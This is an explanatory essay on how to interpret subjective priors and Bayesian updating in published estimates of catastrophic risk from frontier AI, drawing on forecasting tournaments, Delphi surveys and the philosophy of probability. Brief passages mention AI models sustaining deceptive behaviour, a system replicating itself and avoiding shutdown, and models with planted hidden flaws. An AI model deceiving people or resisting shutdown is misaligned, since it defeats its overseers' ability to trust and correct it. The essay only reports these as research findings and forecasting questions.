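# Interpreting Subjective Priors in Bayesian Estimates of Frontier AI Risk

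## What a Bayesian estimate of AI risk contains

A Bayesian estimate of AI risk is a probability that advanced AI will cause some serious harm. The estimator starts with an initial probability and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it as evidence comes in. Most such estimates concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the harms range from very large financial losses to human extinction. The worst of these outcomes have never happened, so nobody can calculate their probability from past records. The starting point is therefore usually a subjective prior, which is a probability that someone sets by judgement rather than from observed frequencies in comparable cases.

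Estimates of this kind vary widely. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024), which reports the results, defines existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The median estimate began at 0.10% in the "skeptic" group and 25% in the "concerned" group, a 250-fold difference. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

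The factor of 250 between the two medians is poor evidence of how far apart experts in general are, because the institute picked the two groups for their disagreement. It recruited 11 people who had earlier put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Forecasts also varied within each group. The skeptics' opening forecasts ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, a far wider spread in ratio terms than the gap between the medians, and the concerned group's ran from 4% to 65%.

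### From prior to posterior

A Bayesian calculation has three parts. The prior is the probability held before some piece of evidence comes into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The posterior is the probability that results. Bayes's theorem connects them most simply in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the theorem reads:

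P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

A forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a prior of 2% has prior odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Suppose a safety test then reveals a dangerous capability. The forecaster thinks this finding had a 52% probability in a world headed for catastrophe and a 20% probability otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 0.52/0.20 = 2.6. The posterior odds are 0.0204 × 2.6, or about 0.053, and converting them back to a probability gives 0.053/1.053, or about 5%. The 2%, the 52% and the 20% are all judgements. The likelihood ratio can be as subjective as the prior, because nobody has a sample of worlds headed for catastrophe in which to count how often the test gives this result.

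Forecasters seldom state likelihood ratios, but their conditional forecasts imply them. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change the participants' minds the most in expectation. Each participant estimated the probability of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe given a "yes". The study illustrates the scale with an invented participant who starts at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes"; the risk becomes 6.2% after a "yes" and 29.7% after a "no". These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.2 for the "yes" and about 1.27 for the "no". Weighted by their probabilities, the two posteriors average to the original 25%. A coherent forecaster can expect the estimate to change but not to rise or fall on average, because an expected rise or fall would be a reason to revise the estimate now.

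Resolving the actual cruxes was expected to reduce disagreement only slightly. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of a skeptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 in expectation.

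The 25% figure is a posterior relative to everything the forecaster had already read and thought about, and it becomes the prior for whatever evidence arrives next. The number alone does not show how much of it came from the forecaster's starting prior and how much from the evidence. In odds, the opening medians were 1 to 3 and 1 to 999, which differ by a factor of 333. Two forecasters with a shared prior of 1% could arrive at those odds if one read the whole body of evidence as a likelihood ratio of 33 in favour of catastrophe and the other read it as a ratio of about 10 against. They could also arrive at those odds by reading all the evidence identically, if their prior odds differed by a factor of 333.

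The study contains signs of disagreement over both priors and likelihood ratios. Skeptics leaned on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. This looks like a difference in priors, specifically in the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how probable a new case is. But the concerned group was also more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which is a difference in likelihood ratios. The participants themselves probably could not have divided their disagreement cleanly between the two.

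### One event or a rate

So far the hypothesis has been a single event, that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, with one probability attached to it. Much of what safety researchers measure is instead a rate, such as how often a model fails per attempt or how many attacks in a thousand get past a safeguard. An unknown rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior has to be a distribution over possible rates.

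The standard choice is the beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior has two positive parameters, and its density at a rate θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a+b). Suppose a tester then observes k events in n trials. The probability of that result is proportional to θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k), and multiplying the two expressions simply adds the exponents, so that the posterior is again a beta distribution, Beta(a+k, b+n−k). Its mean is

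(a + k) / (a + b + n)

In the beta-binomial model, the prior's parameters act like earlier observations. A prior of Beta(1, 49) has the weight of 50 imaginary trials with one failure, so its mean is 2%. If 3 of 200 real attempts then get past the safeguard, the posterior mean is (1+3)/(50+200), or 1.6%, close to the observed 1.5%. A prior of Beta(10, 490) also has a mean of 2% but ten times the weight, so the same data lower the estimate only to 13/700, about 1.9%. Reporting only "a prior of 2%" for a rate therefore omits the prior's weight, which determines how much the data change the estimate.

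The formula assumes exchangeable trials, meaning that their order or labels make no difference to one's probabilities. Two hundred attempts on the same safeguard with the same method may be close enough to exchangeable. Catastrophe by 2100 has no obvious trials. An analyst could count each year as one, but 2027 and 2077 are hardly interchangeable when the technology changes so much between them, and a catastrophe might make further trials impossible.

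A precisely measured rate can also leave the probability of the event that matters unclear. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives two examples in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), where "p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. In one body of evidence, models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. In another, models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. More runs would make both rates more precise, but no number of runs could establish the probability of nuclear war, which also depends on how real crises develop and how far people would defer to a machine's suggestion.

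### Credence, chance and the half-seen die

"Probability" here can mean either a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a statement, or a chance, which is a feature of the world, such as the stable long-run frequency with which a coin lands heads. A person who knows the chance should have a credence equal to it, a rule known as the Principal Principle. The climate-policy paper *Alternative Types of Ambiguity and their Effects on Climate Change Regulation* includes this rule in its definition of a rational decision-maker. The forecasts above are credences. Nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe, and it is debatable whether a single well-defined chance exists.

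Lohn distinguishes two sources of uncertainty using a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, while the hidden faces are fixed but unknown to the observer. Depending on those faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. Lohn offers a probability of 1/3, the share of stars among the faces seen. He also gives a belief of 1/6, the share of all six faces that certainly carry a star, and a plausibility of 4/6, the share that could carry one.

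The answer of 1/3 assumes that the hidden faces carry stars in exactly the same proportion as the visible ones. Observers who see the same faces but make different assumptions will give different answers. Suppose one observer starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every proportion of stars as equally probable. After seeing one star on three faces, this observer gives each hidden face a probability of (1+1)/(1+1+3), or 2/5, of carrying a star. The expected number of stars on the die is then 1 + 3 × 2/5 = 2.2, and the probability of rolling one is 2.2/6, or about 37%. Another observer, who knows that the manufacturer puts a single star on each die, will answer 1/6. Turning the die over to see the hidden faces would end the disagreement, but the roll would be as random as before.

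Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk, and concludes that probability suits the subject badly. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues also start from this ignorance. They trace it to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to models, and the way developers make these systems. Developers fit billions or trillions of internal values to data, which leaves no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. But Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues do not share Lohn's conclusion, and recommend quantitative models with explicit statements of uncertainty. Bayesians would side with them here, since a credence is meant to cover ignorance as well as randomness.

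A single credence mixes uncertainty about chance events with uncertainty about which theory is right. One forecaster may say 25% because she thinks catastrophe depends on accidents that nobody could foresee and has about a one in four chance of happening. Another may say 25% because he is 25% sure of a theory on which catastrophe is nearly inevitable and 75% sure of one on which it is nearly impossible. Strong evidence about which theory is right would move the second forecaster's estimate close to 0 or 100%, but might barely change the first's.

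### How researchers collect the numbers

Expert elicitation is the use of structured procedures to obtain probability judgements from experts. The best-known example for AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. They forecast the long-run dangers and the answers to dozens of shorter-run questions, and could earn money by persuading others.

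The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction due to AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, also gives figures for all causes together. Superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1% and catastrophe at 9%, while experts put them at 6% and 20%.

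Four months of argument changed few minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, finds this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing elusive evidence, but less puzzling if they were people of limited rationality looking to confirm what they already thought. Calling an estimate "Bayesian" can therefore mislead, because a stated probability can always be used as a prior in Bayes's theorem, even if nobody applied the theorem to produce it.

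Estimates also depend on who takes part and how the question is asked. A reader's comment under the institute's announcement quotes the tournament report as stating that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI extinction is common. Another comment cites a public survey in the same report, in which respondents asked for odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, since most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but the effect could be much smaller among participants and still matter.

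*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent exercise, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people finished all three. Experts rated only the risks they claimed relevant knowledge of, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risk domains. For each domain they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

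The panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains, assuming organisations and governments carry on as they do now. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming instead that organisations and governments take pragmatic and cost-effective measures, the mean stayed above 10% in five domains and at 5% or more in all 24. Saeri and colleagues describe these means as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They add that their panellists are risk specialists without a forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

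Adding the probabilities for the 18 domains would be a mistake. If each domain had exactly a 10% probability of catastrophe and all were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If a single underlying event would trigger all 18, that probability would be 10%. The experts did not estimate the probability of at least one catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated.

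A newer survey of lay opinion, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covers the audience of a book talk at Harvard University. Their median probability of existential risk rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. For one person, that change would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 2.3. The paper also reports a "likelihood ratio" of 3,734 to 1, but this measures the evidence that the audience's opinions shifted, not the evidence that a catastrophe is coming. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question was about advanced AI "developed unimpeded", a condition that the institute's participants did not have to assume.

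### Why the figures do not form a ranking

It is tempting to line all these numbers up from the calmest group to the most alarmed. The events are too different for that.

| Study | Respondents | Event | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | Superforecasters; AI experts | Human extinction due to AI | 2100 | Medians 0.38%; 3% |
| Karger and colleagues | Superforecasters; AI experts | AI-caused death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Medians 2.13%; 12% |
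| Rosenberg and colleagues | Skeptics; concerned | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse due to AI | 2100 | Opening medians 0.10%; 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk specialists | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The Delphi panel's 21.5% is more than fifty times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and covers a much shorter period. One person could consistently hold both credences, because the panel's financial threshold, a $100 billion loss, is far less severe than extinction. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when pilot testing showed that some risks already cost more than that every year. They also note that the tournament's definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in theirs, and that the earlier forecasting exercises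 gave correspondingly lower figures for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. The published numbers are not enough to work out how much of the remaining gap is real disagreement.

The choice of average also matters. The Delphi figures are means and the others are medians, and a few high answers pull up a mean. Among the 11 skeptics, the opening forecasts had a median of 0.10% but a mean of 0.54%.

Later writers sometimes change what a figure describes when they repeat it. Lohn correctly introduces the 25% as an estimate of existential catastrophe, but later in the same brief calls it a probability of extinction, which is a narrower event. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters put extinction at roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth as high.

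The best evidence of how much the definition matters comes from the skeptics and the concerned participants, because the same people answered different questions. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI causing the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. That is a 32-fold difference, down from 250-fold. When they asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%. A large part of the gap, then, is a disagreement about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

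## What a posterior means when its prior is not a frequency

To apply Bayes's theorem, a forecaster multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio, whether the prior came from a thousand past cases or from a guess. But the meaning of the result depends on the kind of prior. If the prior was a frequency, the posterior is the frequency among the cases that share the new evidence. If the prior was a person's credence, the posterior is the credence that person should hold after seeing the evidence. Sometimes an analyst chooses a prior for convenience and nobody ever believed it. The posterior is then only what someone would believe if they had started from that prior.

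Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, distinguishes three kinds of Bayesian. A subjective Bayesian uses a prior that represents her beliefs before she sees the data. A formal Bayesian uses a prior that is customary for the problem, easy to handle, or known to give robust estimates. A model-based Bayesian takes the prior from the same source as the rest of the statistical model, such as knowledge of how a machine works. Ritov doubts that model-based Bayesians deserve the name, since every frequentist would accept such a prior.

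Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are subjective in Ritov's sense, or at least are presented that way. A tester who puts a Beta(1, 1) prior on a safeguard's failure rate because other testers do so is a formal Bayesian. Some set-ups also allow model-based priors. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, plants a hidden flaw in ten of them and hands an auditor one at random. The auditor's prior of 10% is the proportion of models with the flaw. If a test flags 52% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, it will flag on average 5.2 of the ten flawed models and 18 of the 90 sound ones. The probability that a flagged model is flawed is therefore 5.2/23.2, or about 22%, and the developer could check this by running the test on all 100. The likelihood ratio is 2.6, the same as in the earlier example of a forecaster who moved from 2% to 5% on catastrophe. But no one can check the forecaster's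 5% this way, because there is no set of 100 worlds in which to count catastrophes.

Ritov mainly criticizes subjective Bayesians. He argues that when a model has more unknown quantities than observations, it is hard or even impossible to hold a genuine belief about all of them together, and a prior that seems natural can mislead badly. Formal priors often work well in such models, but they do not represent anyone's beliefs. Ritov thinks a posterior has no basis without a well-founded prior, unless all reasonable priors give practically the same posterior. He also argues that Thomas Bayes's own approach was model-based. In Bayes's 1763 paper, someone throws a ball onto a table, then throws a second ball n times and counts how often it stops to the right of the first. All n+1 throws are made the same way, so the first ball is equally likely to take any place in the order from leftmost to rightmost.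 Every count from 0 to n therefore has probability 1/(n+1). This is equivalent to a uniform prior on the unknown rate, and it follows from the way the balls are thrown.

In an appendix, Richard Price, who submitted the paper after Bayes's death, imagined a lottery in which 110 draws had produced ten blanks for every prize. He calculated a probability of 0.2506 that the true ratio of blanks to prizes lay between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1. The table in Bayes's example justified a uniform prior. Price's arithmetic is correct given the same prior, but Ritov finds no argument in Price for applying it to lotteries.

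### Two analysts and a series of drugs

An example from *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (Rognon-Vael and Rossell, 2025) shows how two posteriors can look alike but differ in meaning. A pharmaceutical company tests one drug after another, and each drug has its own true cure rate. Unknown to the company, these rates follow a Beta(2, 11) distribution, with a mean of 2/13, or 15.4%. One analyst happens to use Beta(2, 11) as the prior. Another uses Beta(4, 9), which also has the weight of 13 imaginary patients but has a mean of 30.8%. The formula for the posterior mean gives the following results.

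| Trial result | Posterior mean from Beta(2, 11) | Posterior mean from Beta(4, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cures in 30 patients | 16.3% | 20.9% |
| 17 cures in 100 patients | 16.8% | 18.6% |

The 16.3% can be understood without Bayesian philosophy, as an average over the company's drugs. If the company ran many thousands of 30-patient trials and set aside every drug that cured exactly five people, the true cure rates of those drugs would average 16.3%, and their spread would match the whole posterior, Beta(7, 36). The second analyst's posterior, Beta(9, 34), is the right conclusion for someone who believed Beta(4, 9), but it doesn't match the cure rates of any group of drugs the company makes. Across the drugs with five cures in 30, this analyst would overestimate the cure rate by between four and five percentage points on average. With 100 patients and 17 cures, the gap is under two points, because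 more data bring the two posteriors closer together.

We can't tell from the calculations alone which analyst is right. If the first analyst had picked Beta(2, 11) on a hunch, her posterior would still match the frequencies, but she would have no grounds for claiming that it did. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), calls a credence that fits reality by luck a "Gettier probability", after a philosophical puzzle about beliefs that are justified and true, but true for reasons unconnected with the justification. A company with good records could check whether its analyst was merely lucky by looking at how its earlier drugs turned out, but a forecaster of extinction has no earlier cases to look at.

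### The case against probabilities for single events

Some critics conclude that a number for AI-caused extinction means nothing at all. Their argument has several steps, which are easier to assess apart:

1. A probability is the frequency of an outcome in a long series of similar cases.
2. AI-caused extinction does not belong to any such series.
3. It therefore has no probability, and a number offered as one can only report the speaker's confidence.
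4. A report of confidence that no observation could correct gives no information about the world.
5. Policy should therefore not rely on such numbers.

Step 1 comes from the mathematician Richard von Mises. As Broad (1937) explains in a review, von Mises allowed probabilities only within a "collectivity", a class of cases in which the frequency of each outcome approaches a limit, and that limit stays the same in any infinite subset chosen without regard to the outcomes. Von Mises accepted the consequence that one person's probability of dying has no meaning, however much a doctor knows about that person's health. A male smoker of 45 belongs to the classes of people over 40, men over 40 and male smokers over 40. Each class has its own death rate, and the classes can be narrowed without end.

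Few people who reject p(doom) would go as far as von Mises, because his view leaves a patient with no answer about how likely an operation is to succeed. The Cosmos Institute's essay does not, since it accepts a forecaster's 17% probability for a ceasefire because about 17% of the events to which the same forecaster gives that number come true. The essay objects to step 4, because there is nothing comparable against which to check a forecaster's numbers for extinction.

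The essay also borrows a point from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues that the choice of reference class is a problem for every interpretation of probability. AI-caused extinction could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or a transition to a new kind of intelligence, and each description leads to a different probability. This explains some of the disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned group. But if every interpretation has this problem, it also affects hospital statistics applied to one patient. The problem makes any particular p(doom) hard to defend, but it doesn't by itself make p(doom) meaningless.

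Step 4 also needs care. *Not Even Wrong* asks what outcome would show that a 30% probability of catastrophe was wrong. No single outcome could, just as no single toss of a fair coin could show that a 50% probability of heads was wrong. Only a collection of forecasts can count against a forecaster, and someone who gives extinction a 30% probability usually also has views about nearer events that can be checked. How much those checks tell us about the distant forecast is a matter of calibration. The results from Rosenberg and colleagues give the critics some support, because the best questions participants could find for the years to 2030 were expected to remove only about a twentieth of their disagreement. This is a reason to distrust the numbers, but it does not show that they are meaningless.

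### Probability as a guide to action

Subjectivists answer the argument by denying step 1. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti a few years later, working independently, took probability to be a person's degree of belief and tied it to how the person would act. In a 1974 preface, reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, de Finetti wrote that "probability does not exist" and compared objective probability to phlogiston and witches. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, argues that he rejected only the idea that probability is an objective property of the world, not probability itself, as readers often think.

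The statistician David Spiegelhalter similarly argues in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist (but it is useful to act like it does)* (2025) that any numerical probability, including one in a weather forecast or a scientific paper, is constructed from judgements and often doubtful assumptions. If he is right, the probability of extinction and the probability of rain are the same kind of number, but differ in how much evidence supports them.

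A degree of belief, or credence, is usually defined in terms of bets, which makes it more definite than a feeling. According to *Probabilism*, a textbook chapter, a person believes something to degree x if she would pay up to £x for a bet that pays £1 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who would pay up to 3p for a bet that pays £1 if a serious AI accident happens next year therefore has a credence of 3% that one will happen.

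A forecaster whose betting prices are inconsistent can lose money for certain. Suppose she puts the probability that next year's worst AI incident begins as an accident at 3%, as deliberate misuse at 2%, and as one or the other at 10%. She will then sell a $1 ticket on accident for 3 cents, sell another on misuse for 2 cents, and buy one on "accident or misuse" for 10 cents, which leaves her 5 cents down. She can't win this back, because she would owe any dollar she won on the ticket she bought to the holder of one of the tickets she sold. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

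Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the two theorems behind the Dutch book argument. Anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and anyone whose prices obey the rules is not. The second theorem gets less attention, but the argument fails without it, because if people who obey the rules were also open to sure losses, such losses would be no reason to obey them.

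Leonard Savage based subjective probability on preferences instead of betting prices. He showed that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring A to C if she prefers A to B and B to C, chooses as if she were maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) presents a related system of five axioms, one of which assumes a supply of standard events against which the probability of other events can be measured. For example, a forecaster can compare an AI catastrophe with drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, and adjust the number of red balls until the two seem equally likely.

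Ritov accepts the mathematics of these results, though not necessarily Savage's axioms, but denies that they show what subjective Bayesians want them to show. His clearest case is a related theorem of Abraham Wald. Wald showed that if a statistical procedure can't be improved in some cases without doing worse in others, some Bayesian procedure comes as close to it as one likes. But the prior in that Bayesian procedure depends on how serious each kind of error is and on which quantity the statistician wants to estimate. Two questions about the same data may therefore need two priors, and nobody could sincerely believe both. So a person can act as if she held a prior even though it describes nothing she believes.

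### A bet that nobody can collect

Extinction is an awkward case for the betting definition. Suppose one ticket pays £1 if humanity dies out by 2100 and another pays £1 if it survives. Someone who cares only about money she can spend will pay nothing for the extinction ticket, because she could never spend the winnings. If she has no use for the money before 2100, she will also pay up to £1 for the survival ticket, because losing the pound wouldn't matter to her if humanity died out. Her two prices add up to £1 and obey every rule of probability. Under the betting definition, her credence in extinction is therefore zero, even if she thinks extinction is practically certain.

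According to The Independent's *What's Going to Get You First?*, William Hill normally refused bets on the end of the world because nobody would be left to collect or to pay. The firm quoted odds for the article, with war the favourite at 500 to 1, by allowing for up to 1,000 survivors. Because those bets were on a catastrophe with survivors, the odds do not measure a credence in extinction.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) avoids the difficulty by having the optimist pay first, so that a pessimist who is right can spend the money before the world ends. Caplan gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. Caplan made a similar bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will probably destroy humanity.

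Prepayment makes the bet possible, but the bet's price depends on interest rates as well as on credence. If we ignore interest, Colburn expects to gain if he thinks extinction before 2030 is more than 50% likely, since he then expects to repay less than the $250 he received. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation over about four years, the $250 would be worth about $271 by the deadline, and the threshold would fall to about 46%. If he would otherwise have to borrow at about 19% above inflation, the bet would suit him even if he thought extinction impossible. Caplan acknowledged the role of interest rates on Econlib (2017), describing the Yudkowsky bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, and a commenter there asked how it differed from any other loan.

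Caplan also says that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and that people who took their own view seriously would do so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly sure the world will end by 2030. It has much less force against the median member of the concerned group, who gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Even if all of that risk fell before 2030, someone with a 25% credence would expect to lose on Caplan's terms at ordinary interest rates.

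A better reply is to treat bets as a way of measuring credence rather than as its definition. A credence can exist even when bets measure it badly, just as flour still has a weight when a kitchen scale misreads it in a moving lift. Someone's credence in extinction can also show up in other choices, such as what to research, which laws to support and how much to save for old age. Ramsey moved in this direction in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*. According to the archive's description, the note replaces his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

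Hájek points out that this reply weakens the Dutch book argument. The Dutch book theorems are about betting prices, so if credences can differ from betting prices, proving that prices must obey the rules of probability does not prove that credences must. Comparison with standard events does not fully repair the argument, because Savage-style axioms define "more likely" through preferences over prizes, and a prize that arrives with extinction is worth nothing. The forecaster has to judge directly whether extinction is more or less likely than drawing the red ball. People seem able to make such judgements, but they are then giving a sincere opinion with nothing staked on it.

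### What coherence guarantees

In this literature, coherence means that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. A coherent forecaster cannot give extinction a higher probability than the death of at least a tenth of humanity, because extinction would include those deaths.

The Dutch book argument rests on idealisations. Hájek notes that it applies to agents who see every logical consequence of their beliefs, and that an incoherent person can protect her money by refusing to bet. The argument also assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts, but for someone who needs $2 for the bus, two bets that pay $1 each may be worth little separately and a great deal together. Finally, losing money is a practical failing, so the argument needs a further step to show that incoherent beliefs are faulty as beliefs.

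The classic argument does not establish the updating rule either. De Finetti defined the probability of A given B through a conditional bet on A, which the bookmaker refunds if B turns out false. Prices for such bets must match the ratio P(A and B)/P(B). That fixes how probable a person should now consider A, supposing B is true. Bayesians have offered further arguments about whether she must adopt that number later, when she learns B.

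Coherence does not make a probability accurate or reasonable. A coherent person could hold the skeptics' final median of 0.12%, the concerned group's 20%, or a probability of 99.9% adopted after a bad dream. Hájek remarks that avoiding sure losses is not the most important thing in betting, since it is better to lose a penny for certain than to accept a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. A coherent forecaster with a badly chosen prior may accept a bet like the second one.

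### Priors from ignorance

A prior that spreads probability evenly on one scale spreads it unevenly on another. This is a problem for the uniform prior, which gives equal weight to all possible values of an unknown quantity. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to express no opinion, which is a natural aim if coherence allows almost any prior.

A forecaster who puts a uniform prior on the probability of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years should give the catastrophe a 50% chance, because that is the prior's mean. She could equally put the uniform prior on a constant annual probability and treat the years as independent given that probability. By Bayes's result for the balls, every number of catastrophic years from 0 to 100 then has probability 1/101, so the probability of at least one is 100/101, or about 99%. In general, dividing the century into n equal periods and putting the uniform prior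 on the probability per period gives n/(n+1).

| Uniform prior on the probability per | Implied probability over a century |
|---|---|
| Century | 50% |
| Decade | 91% |
| Year | 99% |
| Day | 99.997% |

The first and last rows use the same information about AI. A uniform prior on the annual probability gives as much weight to values between 50% and 51% as to values below 1%, which is an extreme opinion about catastrophes. The uniform prior on the century's probability also reflects an opinion, since it implies an even chance that the annual probability is below 0.7%.

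Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that removes one part of this arbitrariness, the dependence on which scale the analyst uses. His prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the planned data would distinguish nearby values of the unknown quantity. Two analysts who follow the rule for the same experiment will get equivalent priors even if one works with the annual probability and the other converts it to a probability for the century. For a yes-or-no trial, the rule gives Beta(1/2, 1/2), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1.

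The rule still depends on what counts as the experiment. If the whole century is a single trial, Jeffreys's prior gives a catastrophe a probability of 50%. If the century is a hundred annual trials of a repeatable catastrophe, the same rule puts Beta(1/2, 1/2) on the annual probability, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 94%. The design of a planned laboratory test specifies what counts as a trial, but a forecaster has to choose how to divide history into trials.

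The physicist Edwin Jaynes defended ignorance priors on the principle that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He argued that restating a problem shouldn't change the prior if it leaves a person's knowledge unchanged. For example, someone who knows nothing about how often an event happens should use the same prior whether she measures time in months or years. The only prior on the rate that meets this condition is proportional to 1 divided by the rate, so rates between 0.1% and 1% a year get as much weight as rates between 1% and 10%. The total weight of this prior is infinite, which is harmless when the data produce a proper posterior. But when no events have been observed, as with AI catastrophe, the posterior still has infinite weight near a rate of zero, so a forecaster can't get a probability from it.

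Jaynes's principle also requires someone to say which restatements of a problem leave the information unchanged. This is hard for AI risk because the method suits a person who knows only a problem's symmetries, while forecasters know a good deal about the technology and disagree about what it implies.

Ignorance can also enter a model through an assumption that nobody would call a prior. Ritov imagines a study of patients from many hospitals whose identities the analyst cannot see. The analyst mainly wants to know how a patient's outcome depends on some treatment measure. Some hospitals have data on two patients and others on only one, depending on the local population. A subjective Bayesian knows of no link between local population and quality of care, so he assumes there is none. This assumption amounts to a firm belief that no link exists, and it lets him use the single-patient hospitals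 to make his estimate more precise. A more cautious analyst compares only patients in the same hospital, so that differences between hospitals cancel out. If a small link does exist, it can bias the Bayesian's result, but the comparison within hospitals remains sound.

### Exchangeability, or why frequencies need judgement too

The drug company's frequency prior would avoid all these problems if the next drug were certain to behave like a random draw from the same distribution as the earlier ones. De Finetti's work explains what kind of assumption this is.

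Suppose a tester plans a series of attacks on a safeguard and regards them as exchangeable. She then gives the same probability to "success, success, failure" as to "success, failure, success", and likewise for every other reordering, however long the series. De Finetti's representation theorem, which he proved in *La prévision* (1937), shows that her credences are exactly those of someone who believes that each attack has the same unknown chance of success, spreads a prior over the possible values of that chance, and treats the attacks as independent once the chance is known.

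Suppose the tester also thinks, as Bayes did with his balls, that every number of successes is equally probable. Two successes in three attacks then have a probability of 1/4, divided equally among three possible orders, so each order has a probability of 1/12. Three successes in four attacks have a probability of 1/5, divided equally among four orders, so each has 1/20. After seeing "success, success, failure", the tester should therefore assign the next attack a success probability of (1/20)/(1/12) = 3/5, the same answer that a Beta(1, 1) prior gives. She has learned from experience using only her credences about observable attacks, without reference to an unknown chance.

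De Finetti could thus use the ordinary methods of statistics without believing in objective chances. The theorem requires a sequence that could continue indefinitely. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, but each red card makes the next one less likely to be red, a pattern that an unknown fixed chance can't produce.

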